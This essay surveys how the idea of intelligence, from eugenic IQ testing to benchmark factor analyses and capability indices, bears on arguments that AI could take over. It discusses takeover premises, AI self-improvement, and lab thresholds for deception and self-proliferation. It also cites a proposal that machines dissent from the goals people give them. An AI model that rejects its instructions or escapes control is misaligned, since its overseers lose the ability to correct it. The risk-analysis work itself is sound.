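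Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics" for improving human stock by selective breeding, set out in 1869 to show that people inherit mental ability and that it determines their success. In 1905 Alfred Binet designed a test to find French children who needed special teaching. American psychologists, several of them eugenicists, adapted it to rank everyone, and gave tests to 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War. Carl Brigham used the results to place "Nordic" Americans above other groups, and his work contributed to much stricter immigration laws. He later admitted that his analysis of inherited racial differences was baseless.

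Cave sees five ways this past may affect thinking about AI, two of which bear on catastrophe. The first concerns a 2014 article in which Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell and two other scientists wrote that "everything that civilization has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Cave thinks this is false unless "intelligence" covers every human talent. Even Galton gave zeal and hard work some of the credit, and the psychologist Ian Deary, in an introduction to intelligence testing, says the tests don't measure creativity, wisdom or leadership. This is a good objection regardless of the history. The advantage premise gets much of its appeal from sentences like the one Cave quotes. If civilisation also took effort and cooperation, a machine that is only good at reasoning lacks part of what gave people their power.

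Cave also suggests that Westerners fear superintelligence because they have told themselves for centuries that the more intelligent are natural masters, and so expect intelligent machines to enslave them. The researcher Kate Crawford remarked that the loudest voices on the subject were affluent white men. Cave adds that this may be because they have the most to lose if something else has a better claim to the top of the hierarchy.

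Explaining why people fear something doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, so the danger still has to be assessed. Cave doesn't claim otherwise. He takes no position on the science of general intelligence and doesn't want to abandon the word "intelligence". In *AI vs IQ*, a review of a book of essays on the singularity, he even wrote that he "used to be a sceptic" about the idea.

Aristotle was also making a claim about who ought to rule, whereas the advantage premise is about who would. Colonial history poses a different problem for that premise. Europeans conquered much of the world with ships, guns, diseases and organisation, without being more intelligent than the people they conquered. This suggests that intelligence is a poor predictor of who wins. But it also suggests that one group can subjugate another without being more intelligent, so it is no reason to worry less about machines.

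### Gebru and Torres on eugenics and AGI

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile P. Torres, a philosopher, extended the history to the present in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to enhance people with technology, and longtermists, who once included Torres, give great moral weight to the distant future.

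Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025) summarizes Gebru and Torres's paper of the same title, which describes two waves of eugenics. First-wave eugenicists tried to control who had children. Second-wave eugenicists, following advances in genetic engineering, hoped to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres trace transhumanism to first-wave eugenicists, and the push to build AGI to transhumanism. They also trace the TESCREAL movements' "obsession with IQ" to the first wave.

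Some of their evidence is about intelligence itself. Bjarnason's *AI and Esoteric Fascism*, a polemical blog post, reproduces a passage in which they report that leading figures have approvingly cited Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. They also quote a 2002 paper in which Bostrom listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible existential risks. He worried that if intellectually accomplished people went on having fewer children, humanity might become "less brainy but more fertile". So Bostrom once treated intelligence as a heritable quantity that a population could lose. His later book discusses selecting embryos for intelligence as a route to superintelligence, but his argument that a machine could take over doesn't rely on embryo selection.

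Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* defends several of the movements. Brennan grants that they share assumptions, for instance that human minds aren't unique and that AI will help to decide the future. Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks people will die if AI is delayed, both accept these. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the beliefs as holding them all, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Brennan thinks the real dispute is factual, because anyone who believes AI might kill everyone within 30 years will naturally put it ahead of climate change. This defence of the movements' reasoning and conduct is right as far as it goes, but it does little to answer the complaint about intelligence.

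Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they write that engineers can evaluate a system with a specific application, but that nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. They want developers to build "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead. Drexler had recommended something close to this under the name of services, and someone who fears an AI takeover could fully accept the argument. The claim that nobody can properly test such a system is a little too strong, since testers can check a general system for particular dangers without listing all its uses, though a clean result covers only the dangers they thought of.

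At an event that Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Gebru called the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse two sides of the same coin. She argued that both stories draw attention away from exploited workers, stolen data and biased systems. Her complaint is about priorities, and it could be entirely fair even if the apocalypse were possible.

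### Risk arguments that never mention IQ

There is a documented link between the politics of IQ and the theory of machine intelligence. The statement by 52 experts that Legg and Hutter discussed appeared in the *Wall Street Journal* in 1994, in response to the controversy over *The Bell Curve*. A critic quoted by Bjarnason found that Legg cited it again in his 2008 doctoral thesis as "an especially interesting definition". However, Legg and Hutter replaced the capacities in the statement with their effects, and removing the citation would not change any agent's score.

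The same test can be applied to two other arguments, and neither would be weaker if every IQ test ever given had been worthless. LessWrong's wiki page on general intelligence begins with chimpanzees, whose DNA is about 95 per cent the same as ours and whose brains are a third the size. People learn far more kinds of thing, and the page's explanation is that human brains must contain some set of factors that chimpanzee brains lack. This comparison between species doesn't require a ranking of people. Neither does Carlsmith's argument, which lists abilities such as hacking and persuasion.

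Some arguments about AI risk depend on differences between people. Chalmers compared Turing's design ability with an average person's and counted IQ points per decade, and Bostrom placed a dull person and a brilliant one on a single scale of intelligence. Anyone who uses such comparisons as evidence has to answer the critics of intelligence testing.

The logical version of the criticism is broader because it applies to any definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues examined well-known definitions of human-level AI and found a value judgment in each. OpenAI's refers to "most economically valuable work", which implies that other work matters less. Steve Wozniak, a founder of Apple, proposed testing whether a machine could enter an ordinary American home and make coffee, whereas other definitions leave out physical tasks. A machine could meet one definition and fail another, so whether it counts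 as human-level depends partly on what the definition's writer values. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also note that Bostrom doesn't require superintelligence to be "general", so criticism of generality only partly applies to his view.

Writers on AI risk make such a choice too, as Muehlhauser had acknowledged when he proposed weighting abilities by human concerns. Few people will object to singling out the abilities that threaten human survival or control, but more may object to measuring those abilities before measuring, say, discrimination in hiring. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues similarly write that the best standard for assessing risk depends on which risks one considers most important, and that it may not be the best standard for measuring progress.

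They also borrow the idea of inductive risk from the philosophy of science, which holds that the more harmful an error would be, the more our values should influence how much evidence we demand. This idea can help the people they criticise. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would do 100 times as much harm as taking an unnecessary precaution. The precaution is then worth taking whenever the chance of danger is above 1 in 101, or about 1 per cent. A critic who disputes the figure of 100 has to say what the right figure is.

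Another choice they identify is what they call the instrumentality thesis, the view that intelligence is purely a means to whatever ends an agent has. Müller and Cannon had treated the ability to question one's goals as part of general intelligence. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues treat it as something society could choose to build, and imagine machines that dissent from the goals people give them. They find such machines attractive, but people who fear losing control of AI would want to avoid building a capable machine that rejects its instructions.

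Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal of AI research* that pursuing AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals, partly because it creates an illusion that they agree on what they are pursuing. Many people who expect AGI to be disastrous would also be glad if researchers stopped treating it as their main goal.

### Mitchell on the dial

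The comparison with chimpanzees holds up despite the history of testing, but it leaves open what the human advantage consists of, a question cognitive scientists have studied. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), Melanie Mitchell, Russell's opponent in the Munk debate, described four mistakes that lead people to expect too much of AI. They take a narrow success for a step towards general intelligence, assume that what is easy for people will be easy for machines, describe programs with words like "understand" that overstate what the programs do, and suppose that intelligence is all in the brain, when it also depends on the body, the emotions and culture. She illustrated the first mistake with an old joke about a monkey who climbed a tree and reported progress towards the Moon. Language models have since made more progress than the joke suggests, because training on text turned out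 to help with many other tasks.

Mitchell (2024) applied this objection to arguments about AI catastrophe in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence*, an essay for *Science*. She wrote that most cognitive scientists would agree that intelligence is a complicated combination of general and specialised abilities, mostly adapted to a particular niche, and not a quantity that can be "arbitrarily dialed up and down". She also thought that understanding and learning from other people probably matter more to a person's success than "optimization power".

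Against the growth premise, Mitchell argued that people can't easily re-engineer their own brains, and that if intelligence depends on many interacting parts and on a surrounding culture, a machine probably won't have "seamless access" to its own software either. But a machine can improve on its own design without understanding how it works. It can change the training program, train a successor and keep the result if it scores better. Mitchell's point is still a reason to expect slower progress, because every trial takes computing power and time, and a change that helps one ability may damage another.

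Mitchell supported her doubts about paper-clip machines by quoting Katja Grace, an AI risk researcher, who called taking over the universe as a step towards almost any human goal "entirely laughable". But the idea is laughable partly because no human could do it, and people who had a real chance of conquering their neighbours have quite often taken it.

Mitchell ended by noting that scholars had wrongly expected machines to need general intelligence to win at chess, translate or hold a conversation. She concluded that we should distrust our intuitions about intelligence. We could also conclude that a machine may not need general intelligence to break into a bank or plan a war, which had worried Armstrong.

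Two days after the essay appeared, Xu (2024) disputed several of its points in *Response to “Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence”*, though as a researcher on AGI rather than as someone warning about it. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes four researchers, two of them philosophers, who argue in *Nature* that today's systems already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. If they are right, general intelligence has not by itself led to catastrophe, which is a problem for anyone who treats it as the point of no return.

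### Gopnik's experiments

The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further than Mitchell and denies that general intelligence exists, whether natural or artificial. She thinks there are different abilities that interfere with one another. The trade-off she discusses most is between exploring (trying things to find out what happens) and exploiting (using what one already knows to get results). She argues that children are built for exploring and adults for exploiting.

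In one experiment behind this, Lucas, Bridgers and colleagues, including Gopnik (2014), showed preschool children and university students a box that lit up when the right blocks were on it. Both groups saw evidence that it took two blocks together to light the box. The children accepted this unusual rule more quickly. The students tended to keep looking for a single block responsible, presumably because most machines they knew worked that way.

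Neither group is simply cleverer, because the better choice depends on how many chances are left. Suppose a familiar slot machine pays 60 pence a play, and a new one either always pays £1 or never pays, with equal odds. With one play left, the familiar machine is better, because the new one is worth only 50 pence on average. With ten plays left, which is closer to a child's situation, the familiar machine brings in £6. Trying the new one first, and switching back if it pays nothing, brings in £10 half the time and £5.40 the other half, an average of £7.70.

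The calculation also shows the limits of the objection, because a single player can follow both policies, depending on how many plays remain. Developers can let an AI system explore during training and exploit afterwards, or have one copy try the new machine and pass the result to a thousand others. The trade-off is a good reason to doubt that any one way of behaving is best everywhere, but an AI system could still be better than people at both exploring and exploiting.

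Gopnik also contrasts imitation with innovation. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2024), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested about 40 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The ruler is the object people associate with a compass, but the teapot has a round base to trace. The best model did about as well as the adults when asked which objects go together. When asked to solve the problem, children chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time and adults about 95 per cent, while the models ranged from under 10 to about 75 per cent.

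Gopnik and her colleagues took this as evidence that the models pass on what people have already discovered and are poor at discovering anything new. But the models dated from 2023, and their results varied too widely to show much about what the method can achieve. AI systems have since proved mathematical theorems that nobody had proved before, which is hard to describe as imitation. The contrast between imitation and discovery may be more accurate where a discovery depends on handling objects and there is no quick way to check an answer.

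### Large models as cultural technologies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that if a language model mostly passes on other people's discoveries, it has more in common with a library than with a mind. Their co-author Cosma Shalizi wrote the critique of *g* that Chalmers cited in 2010.

Farrell and colleagues compare large models with writing and print, which let people use what others have learned, and with markets and bureaucracies, which also condense it. A price sums up a great deal of information about what people want and how hard it is to make, but loses most of the detail. A model condenses the text it learns from in a similar way. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is in effect consulting thousands of earlier applicants. They say that making the models bigger won't turn them into agents, because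 the models only generate text and images and have no conception of truth.

Farrell and colleagues call the capacity to learn from others "arguably the secret of human evolutionary success". This supports the earlier objection to Russell's chimpanzee example, that human power doesn't come from any one brain. But a model trained on much of what people have written starts with a large share of the knowledge they have passed on, so the theory is also a reason to expect such models to be very capable.

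The models could still do harm under this comparison, and Farrell and colleagues write that it makes their potential impact larger. Their example is the financial crisis of 2008, which happened without a hostile artificial mind. They trace it partly to central banks that reduced the economy to a few variables and paid little attention to housing. They conclude that societies need new institutions to restrain the technology, as editors and libel law restrained print, and that talk of superintelligent agents distracts from building them.

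The natural reply is that a cultural technology can still do harm if it acts on its own. Unlike a library, a model can send an email once a developer gives it tools, a goal and permission to keep going, and companies now sell such systems. If one empties someone's bank account, the harm is much the same whether or not the model inside has beliefs of its own. Farrell and colleagues allow that agent-like systems may arrive one day, since human brains show they are possible, but in 2025 they treated such systems as hypothetical and quite separate from large models.

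They haven't come closer to accepting the reply. Farrell wrote in August 2025 that the view "pushes Singularity thinking to one side" (reprinted in New Savanna's *LLMs as cultural technologies*, 2025). In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". That may be true of a model by itself, but Carlsmith's premises are about what a whole system can plan and do, and a system can meet them even if one of its parts is a kind of library.

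## 2023–2026: Whether AI abilities fit on one scale

In 2023 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to a complaint on Twitter that arguments for an intelligence explosion depend on Platonism, the idea that intelligence is a perfect essence separate from the particular things minds can do. He argued that they only need intelligence to exist in the loose way that strength does. A weightlifter is stronger than a toddler, even though strength involves many muscles and nobody has an exact formula for combining them. Different measures of strength correlate, and so do different measures of thinking. For example, scores on the math and verbal parts of the SAT, a US university entrance test, correlate at 0.72.

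His other argument came from the history of AI. What the AI researcher Richard Sutton called the "bitter lesson" is that general methods using ever more computing power have repeatedly outperformed methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a field. Developers had improved language models at many tasks at once, largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. Alexander concluded that it is useful to think of intelligence as one thing that a system can have more of.

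The comparison with strength shows that "more intelligent" can mean something without an exact scale. The SAT figure is weaker evidence, because it is about people. One critic illustrated this with an invented "football quotient", a total of someone's scores for dribbling, shooting and so on. It would be a useful summary of human players, but GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, might come in the top 1 per cent on a written exam about football and would score nothing on the pitch, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. The critic thought that g exists in people because nearly all of them have working eyes, a long-term memory and basic control of their limbs. An AI system can lack any of these.

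Another reader agreed that AI systems have no g, with the large exception of the computing power behind them, but thought an intelligence explosion could happen even if intelligence is a bundle of capacities. This reader called that version of the argument only slightly weaker, not much weaker as the person on Twitter had said. How much weaker it is depends on whether improving one capacity improves the others.

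### How a common factor can arise without a common cause

Researchers can now give hundreds of language models the same tests, much as Spearman compared schoolboys across subjects. They usually analyse the scores with factor analysis or a simpler relative, principal component analysis. Both methods look for a few weighted totals that reproduce most of the differences between the models. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the best single total (the first component) explains this share of the differences, or variance:

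(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If ten tests all correlate with one another at 0.6, their first principal component explains (1 + 9 × 0.6)/10, or 64 per cent, of the variance. At the same correlation, the figure is 80 per cent for two tests and about 60 per cent for a hundred, so a study with fewer tests gets a higher figure. Even ten unrelated tests give 10 per cent.

Godfrey Thomson's theory of overlapping processes can explain a pattern like this without a general faculty. Suppose a mind contains 100 small processes that vary independently, and each test uses 60 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will share about 36 processes, so their scores will correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. Ten such tests produce the same 64 per cent, although hardly any process is used in all ten.

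*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) also mentions mutualism, a more recent theory that abilities correlate because they help one another develop. In a language model, Thomson's processes might be the many facts and procedures it learned from its training text.

### One factor or three

Early studies disagreed about whether language models' abilities fit on one scale. Burnell, Hao and colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) and concluded that the models' abilities are "not monolithic". Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction, explained 82 per cent of the variance. Models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse. Burnell and colleagues therefore suggested that improving one ability might impair others, as Gopnik argues about minds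 in general.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a strong general factor. They began with 3,862 models from a public collection and removed near-duplicates and withdrawn models, leaving 591. The models' scores on 12 tests all correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for people. The general factor explained 66 per cent of the variance, compared with 40 to 50 per cent in people. They had expected four narrower factors beneath it but found only one, which covered knowledge and reading.

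These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell and colleagues' three factors had correlations of 0.22 to 0.51 with one another, so a general factor could underlie all three, as it does in people. They also had data on only 29 language models, and their statistical analysis fitted the data poorly. Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample, but nine of their 12 scores came from parts of a single examination, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. They acknowledged that using such similar tests may have made the general factor look stronger than it is.

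The *ADELE technical blog* cites the disagreement as a sign that the studies did not meet the conditions for this kind of analysis. One condition is a set of tests that covers most of the relevant abilities. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one. Thurstone had similarly complained that Spearman's general factor changes with the tests used.

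Later studies mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75 per cent of the variance among 156 models on ten benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. It also warns that many of these benchmarks measure the same thing. Krakauer found that the first component explained even more of the variance, 90 per cent, but across only 19 models and five benchmarks.

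### Size, date and training data

Newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, and this alone makes their scores on different tests correlate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives the example of a set of evaluations of models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank models so far apart in the same order.

Krakauer tried to remove this effect by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and keeping only each model's distance from the line. The adjusted scores still correlated at 0.71 on average, and the first component explained 77 per cent of the variance. So among these models, those that were unusually good at mathematics for their date also tended to be unusually good at other things.

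In Ilić and Gignac's sample, models' scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with their number of parameters, the adjustable values a model learns in training. Size therefore accounts for about 29 per cent of the variance in the factor. Scores rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that.

Shared training data is harder to rule out as an explanation. Most language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to raise their scores on benchmarks they know about. A model could therefore score well in every subject because it has trained on similar questions. Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor represents intelligence or "achievement", and Chollet's distinction between learning efficiency and skill raises the same doubt. Testing more models trained on the same text would not resolve it.

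Krakauer argues that the general factor has started to break up. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92 per cent of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when companies introduced models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. Krakauer accepts that the later group, which contains only four models, is too small to confirm the change. The drop may also have occurred because the best models were by then close to full marks on some of the older tests, and small differences near the top of a test are largely noise.

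Krakauer also subtracted the first component and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24. He treats this as evidence of specialised abilities hidden beneath the general one, but the subtraction would produce roughly that number anyway. After an evenly weighted average is removed from five scores, the remainders add up to zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test must be below it on another. Five sets of random scores treated this way would correlate at −0.25 on average. The individual correlations are more informative than their average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic with programming, which suggests at least two groups of skills.

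Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar mixture from a wider range of benchmarks. The first component explained about half the variance. Models scored high on a second, much weaker component if they were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest scorers on it were all versions of Claude, from Anthropic, which had concentrated on programming.

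Epoch AI offers two explanations for the large component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI regards Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the money companies spend on specialised training data as stronger evidence. A test of something no developer had trained for would help decide between the two explanations, but outsiders seldom know what a model has seen in training.

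### One number for every model

Whatever its cause, the common factor is strong enough for researchers to build an index on it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto had built a combined measure in 2024 that relied on a relationship between performance and the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues did without one. They gave each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which determines how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones:

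score = σ(α × (C − D))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The capability estimate was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5, which was released in 2025. Here is what the formula predicts for them on two imaginary benchmarks.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
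| Difficulty 0, slope 1 | 83% | 93% |
| Difficulty 2, slope 4 | 17% | 93% |

The gap between the models is the same in both rows, but it is much clearer on the second benchmark. Researchers can combine easy and hard benchmarks to compare models that were never given the same test.

Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't capture a model's capabilities. They used one because it was simple, and it predicted scores fairly well on benchmarks with plenty of data. Its errors showed some of what it missed. Several Claude models did better than predicted at programming and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse. The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves makes it count roughly twice as much, although the questions haven't changed.

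Epoch AI now publishes a regularly updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a change intended to improve the index's estimates of uncertainty. The index has no maximum, and its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

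The overall score conceals differences in particular abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives two slightly earlier models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, overall scores of 166 and 164. But on software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Their order therefore depends on how the abilities are weighted, as with minds A and C in the table of imaginary minds. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field. The specialists that worried Armstrong, with one overwhelming ability and little else, might therefore have unremarkable scores on the index.

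### Ranks and distances

An index can rank models well and still be a poor measure of how far apart they are. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models had been rising linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. They also compared capability with the time people need for the longest tasks a model can usually complete, and estimated that a gain of 0.55 units corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. The same progress is therefore linear on one scale and exponential on the other, a difficulty that Chalmers and Hutter had noticed in the idea of an intelligence explosion.

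The problem also arises in economics. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate how quickly AI services have become cheaper after adjusting for quality. It estimates that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998 between old and new, but the estimated fall in price changed by 0.49 log points a year. A stable ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the measured gaps between models are stable.

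Ho and colleagues wanted their scale to help people notice a sudden acceleration in AI progress, such as one that AI-run research might cause. In simulations, their method detected a doubling in the rate of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions. It also gave a false alarm in 38 per cent of simulations without an acceleration. When applied to real data, the method showed that the rate of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year.

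A sudden break like this is better evidence of acceleration than a gradual curve. Stretching the scale smoothly changes the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same, but it can make a slow acceleration disappear. Neither pattern identifies the cause, and the 2024 rise came around the time developers were working on reasoning models. According to notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic uses an internal version of the index that covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks.

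### Measuring breadth

Other researchers started with a list of abilities and asked how many a system has. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, proposed "Levels of AGI", a framework that grades systems separately on depth (how well they perform) and breadth (whether they do so on a narrow or wide range of tasks). On depth, a "competent" system performs at least as well as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one matches the top 10 per cent, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone.

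Comparing a system with percentiles of human performance avoids the need to measure distances between minds, and it gives "more intelligent than humans" a fairly clear meaning on each task. Someone still has to decide which tasks count and how many a system must master to be general. Legg had once proposed a single number for every agent, so rating performance and generality separately was a change of approach for him.

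*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which works to reduce the risk of catastrophe. He and his colleagues took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, psychologists' leading account of how human abilities fit together. Each ability is worth up to 10 points.

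| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

The scores for each ability are more useful than the total. GPT-5 gained 30 points overall, but none in speed or in either kind of long-term memory. The psychological theory puts g, the general factor of intelligence, at the top of its hierarchy, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues added up the broad abilities below it. Their total would therefore make sense even if the ten abilities had nothing in common, and the equal weights are a choice they made.

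Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to that choice. Under equal weights, a system with 90 per cent for speed and nothing for storing memories gets nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that a system unable to retain anything new deserves to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes an alternative to the simple average. The method matters because GPT-5, which has a zero for storing memories, would get zero overall if we multiplied the ten scores, as Armstrong did in his model of dangerous specialists.

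The list also reflects its authors' purpose. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities, such as touch and smell, from a list of 16. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the definition with fixing its list in advance, so that nobody can narrow it to the tasks a favoured system does well, but notes that it excludes autonomous agency. A system could score 100 per cent without pursuing any plan of its own, and a system with a much lower score might have the planning and strategic awareness that Carlsmith's argument concerns.

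In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose measuring generality directly instead of "intelligence". They show that models' scores on ARC, Chollet's test of abstract reasoning, do not track which models' answers people prefer. They recommend measuring how well a system performs across many tasks, and how its success falls as the tasks get harder, without assuming that a hidden trait explains the scores. This approach answers critics who deny that there is a general faculty, but averaging across tasks still requires deciding how much weight to give each one, as Legg and Hutter's formula did.

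### What a common factor would prove

For the comparison premise, a strong common factor would justify a rough ranking of AI models, but the higher-ranked model would not be better at everything. Suppose the factor explains 75 per cent of the variance on every test, and the rest varies independently and follows a normal distribution. A model one standard deviation ahead of another on the factor would still lose about one test in nine, and its chance of winning ten tests out of ten would be less than one in three.

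The premise also compares machines with people, whereas the factor studies compare machines only with one another. Most people can solve nearly all the puzzles in some tests of abstract reasoning but do little better than guess at graduate-level science questions, and many models have shown the opposite pattern. No single scale can rank people and these models correctly on both tests. The factor does support Felten's version of the premise, in which machines pass people in one ability after another. If models improve at most things together, the next good model will probably pass people in more abilities, though the factor can't be used to predict when this will happen for any particular ability.

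The growth premise needs a cause that AI systems can improve, and a correlation isn't enough to establish one. In Epoch AI's deep world, a system that improved its successor's underlying ability would also make it better at AI research, if AI research depends on that ability. In the contingent world, every skill needs its own data and effort. AI systems could do that work too, but the speed would depend on how quickly they could get the data, which may be slow for anything that requires experiments. If the common cause is mostly computing power, a system could raise all its abilities together by getting more of it or using it more efficiently. None of this shows that each improvement makes the next one easier. Even if there were no common factor, Chalmers's version would need only one ability that can be used to improve itself, which is skill at designing AI.

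Some arguments that AI will cause catastrophe do depend on general intelligence being a single thing. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* argues that a system either has it or doesn't, much as a set of computing rules either can or can't run every possible program. On this view, developers can't build an AI that is brilliant at engineering but incapable of brilliant scheming, because both abilities come from the same source. They will also get little useful practice on weaker systems, because those work differently. Neither a strong nor a weak common factor in models' test scores would show whether this argument is right, because a property that every model has, or that none has, doesn't affect the correlations between scores.

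The benchmark evidence supports the advantage premise least. Benchmarks of mathematics, science and programming do not measure whether a system could win allies, keep hold of money or outlast an opponent who can cut off its electricity. If hacking, persuasion and strategy rose with a common factor, though, developers could hardly improve a model's useful abilities without improving the dangerous ones, and Chalmers's capacity H would follow G after all. If those abilities varied more independently, a model with a modest overall score could be an exceptional hacker. In either case, developers have to test a model's hacking ability directly to know how good it is.

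## 2023–2026: Ability thresholds in company policies and laws

In 2023 researchers from AI companies, universities and groups concerned with AI risk set out a plan for testing dangerous abilities directly. Their paper, *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023), listed nine: cyber-offence, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running) and self-proliferation (a model's ability to escape and obtain its own computing power).

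Much of this resembles Bostrom's six abilities and Carlsmith's list of tasks. But Bostrom wanted to explain how a machine that was already superintelligent could take power. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test every new model and change their plans if the results were bad. They paired these tests with others that check whether a model tends to use its abilities for harm. Developers can do all of this without deciding whether a model is more intelligent than people.

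Companies soon wrote such lists into their policies. The first three to publish a policy were Anthropic in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such policies. The first shared element it lists is capability thresholds, the levels at which a specific ability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards.

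### Where three companies draw the lines

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, and a year later OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. A model that reaches the lower of the framework's two levels, "High", needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

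Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update merged the risks from automated AI research with those from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The table gives the thresholds from before this update.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
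|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use chemical or biological weapons; a higher threshold covers novel weapons | High: helps people with basic training to create known threats. Critical: enables an expert to create a highly dangerous new one | Gives people with low or moderate resources enough help to add severe harm |
| Cybersecurity | No threshold | High: removes the obstacles to attacks on a large scale. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add severe harm |
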